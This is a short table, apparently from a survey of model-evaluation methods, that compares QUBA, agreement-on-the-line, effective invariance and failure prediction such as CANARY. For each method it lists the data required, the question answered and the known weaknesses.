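| QUBA | Test results for nine qualities | Which model is best overall for a given set of priorities? | Depends on the weights and on the test chosen for each quality |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Labelled clean data, unlabelled shifted data and several networks | Roughly how accurate will a network be after the shift? | Fails when clean accuracy doesn't determine shifted accuracy, or when networks share errors |
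| Effective invariance | Unlabelled images and altered copies | Do a model's answers survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Rewards overconfidence, and is untested for models with equal clean accuracy |
| Failure prediction, such as CANARY | Labelled training and clean validation data, plus access to the network's features | Which answers should a person check? | Misses errors that look typical of the wrong category |
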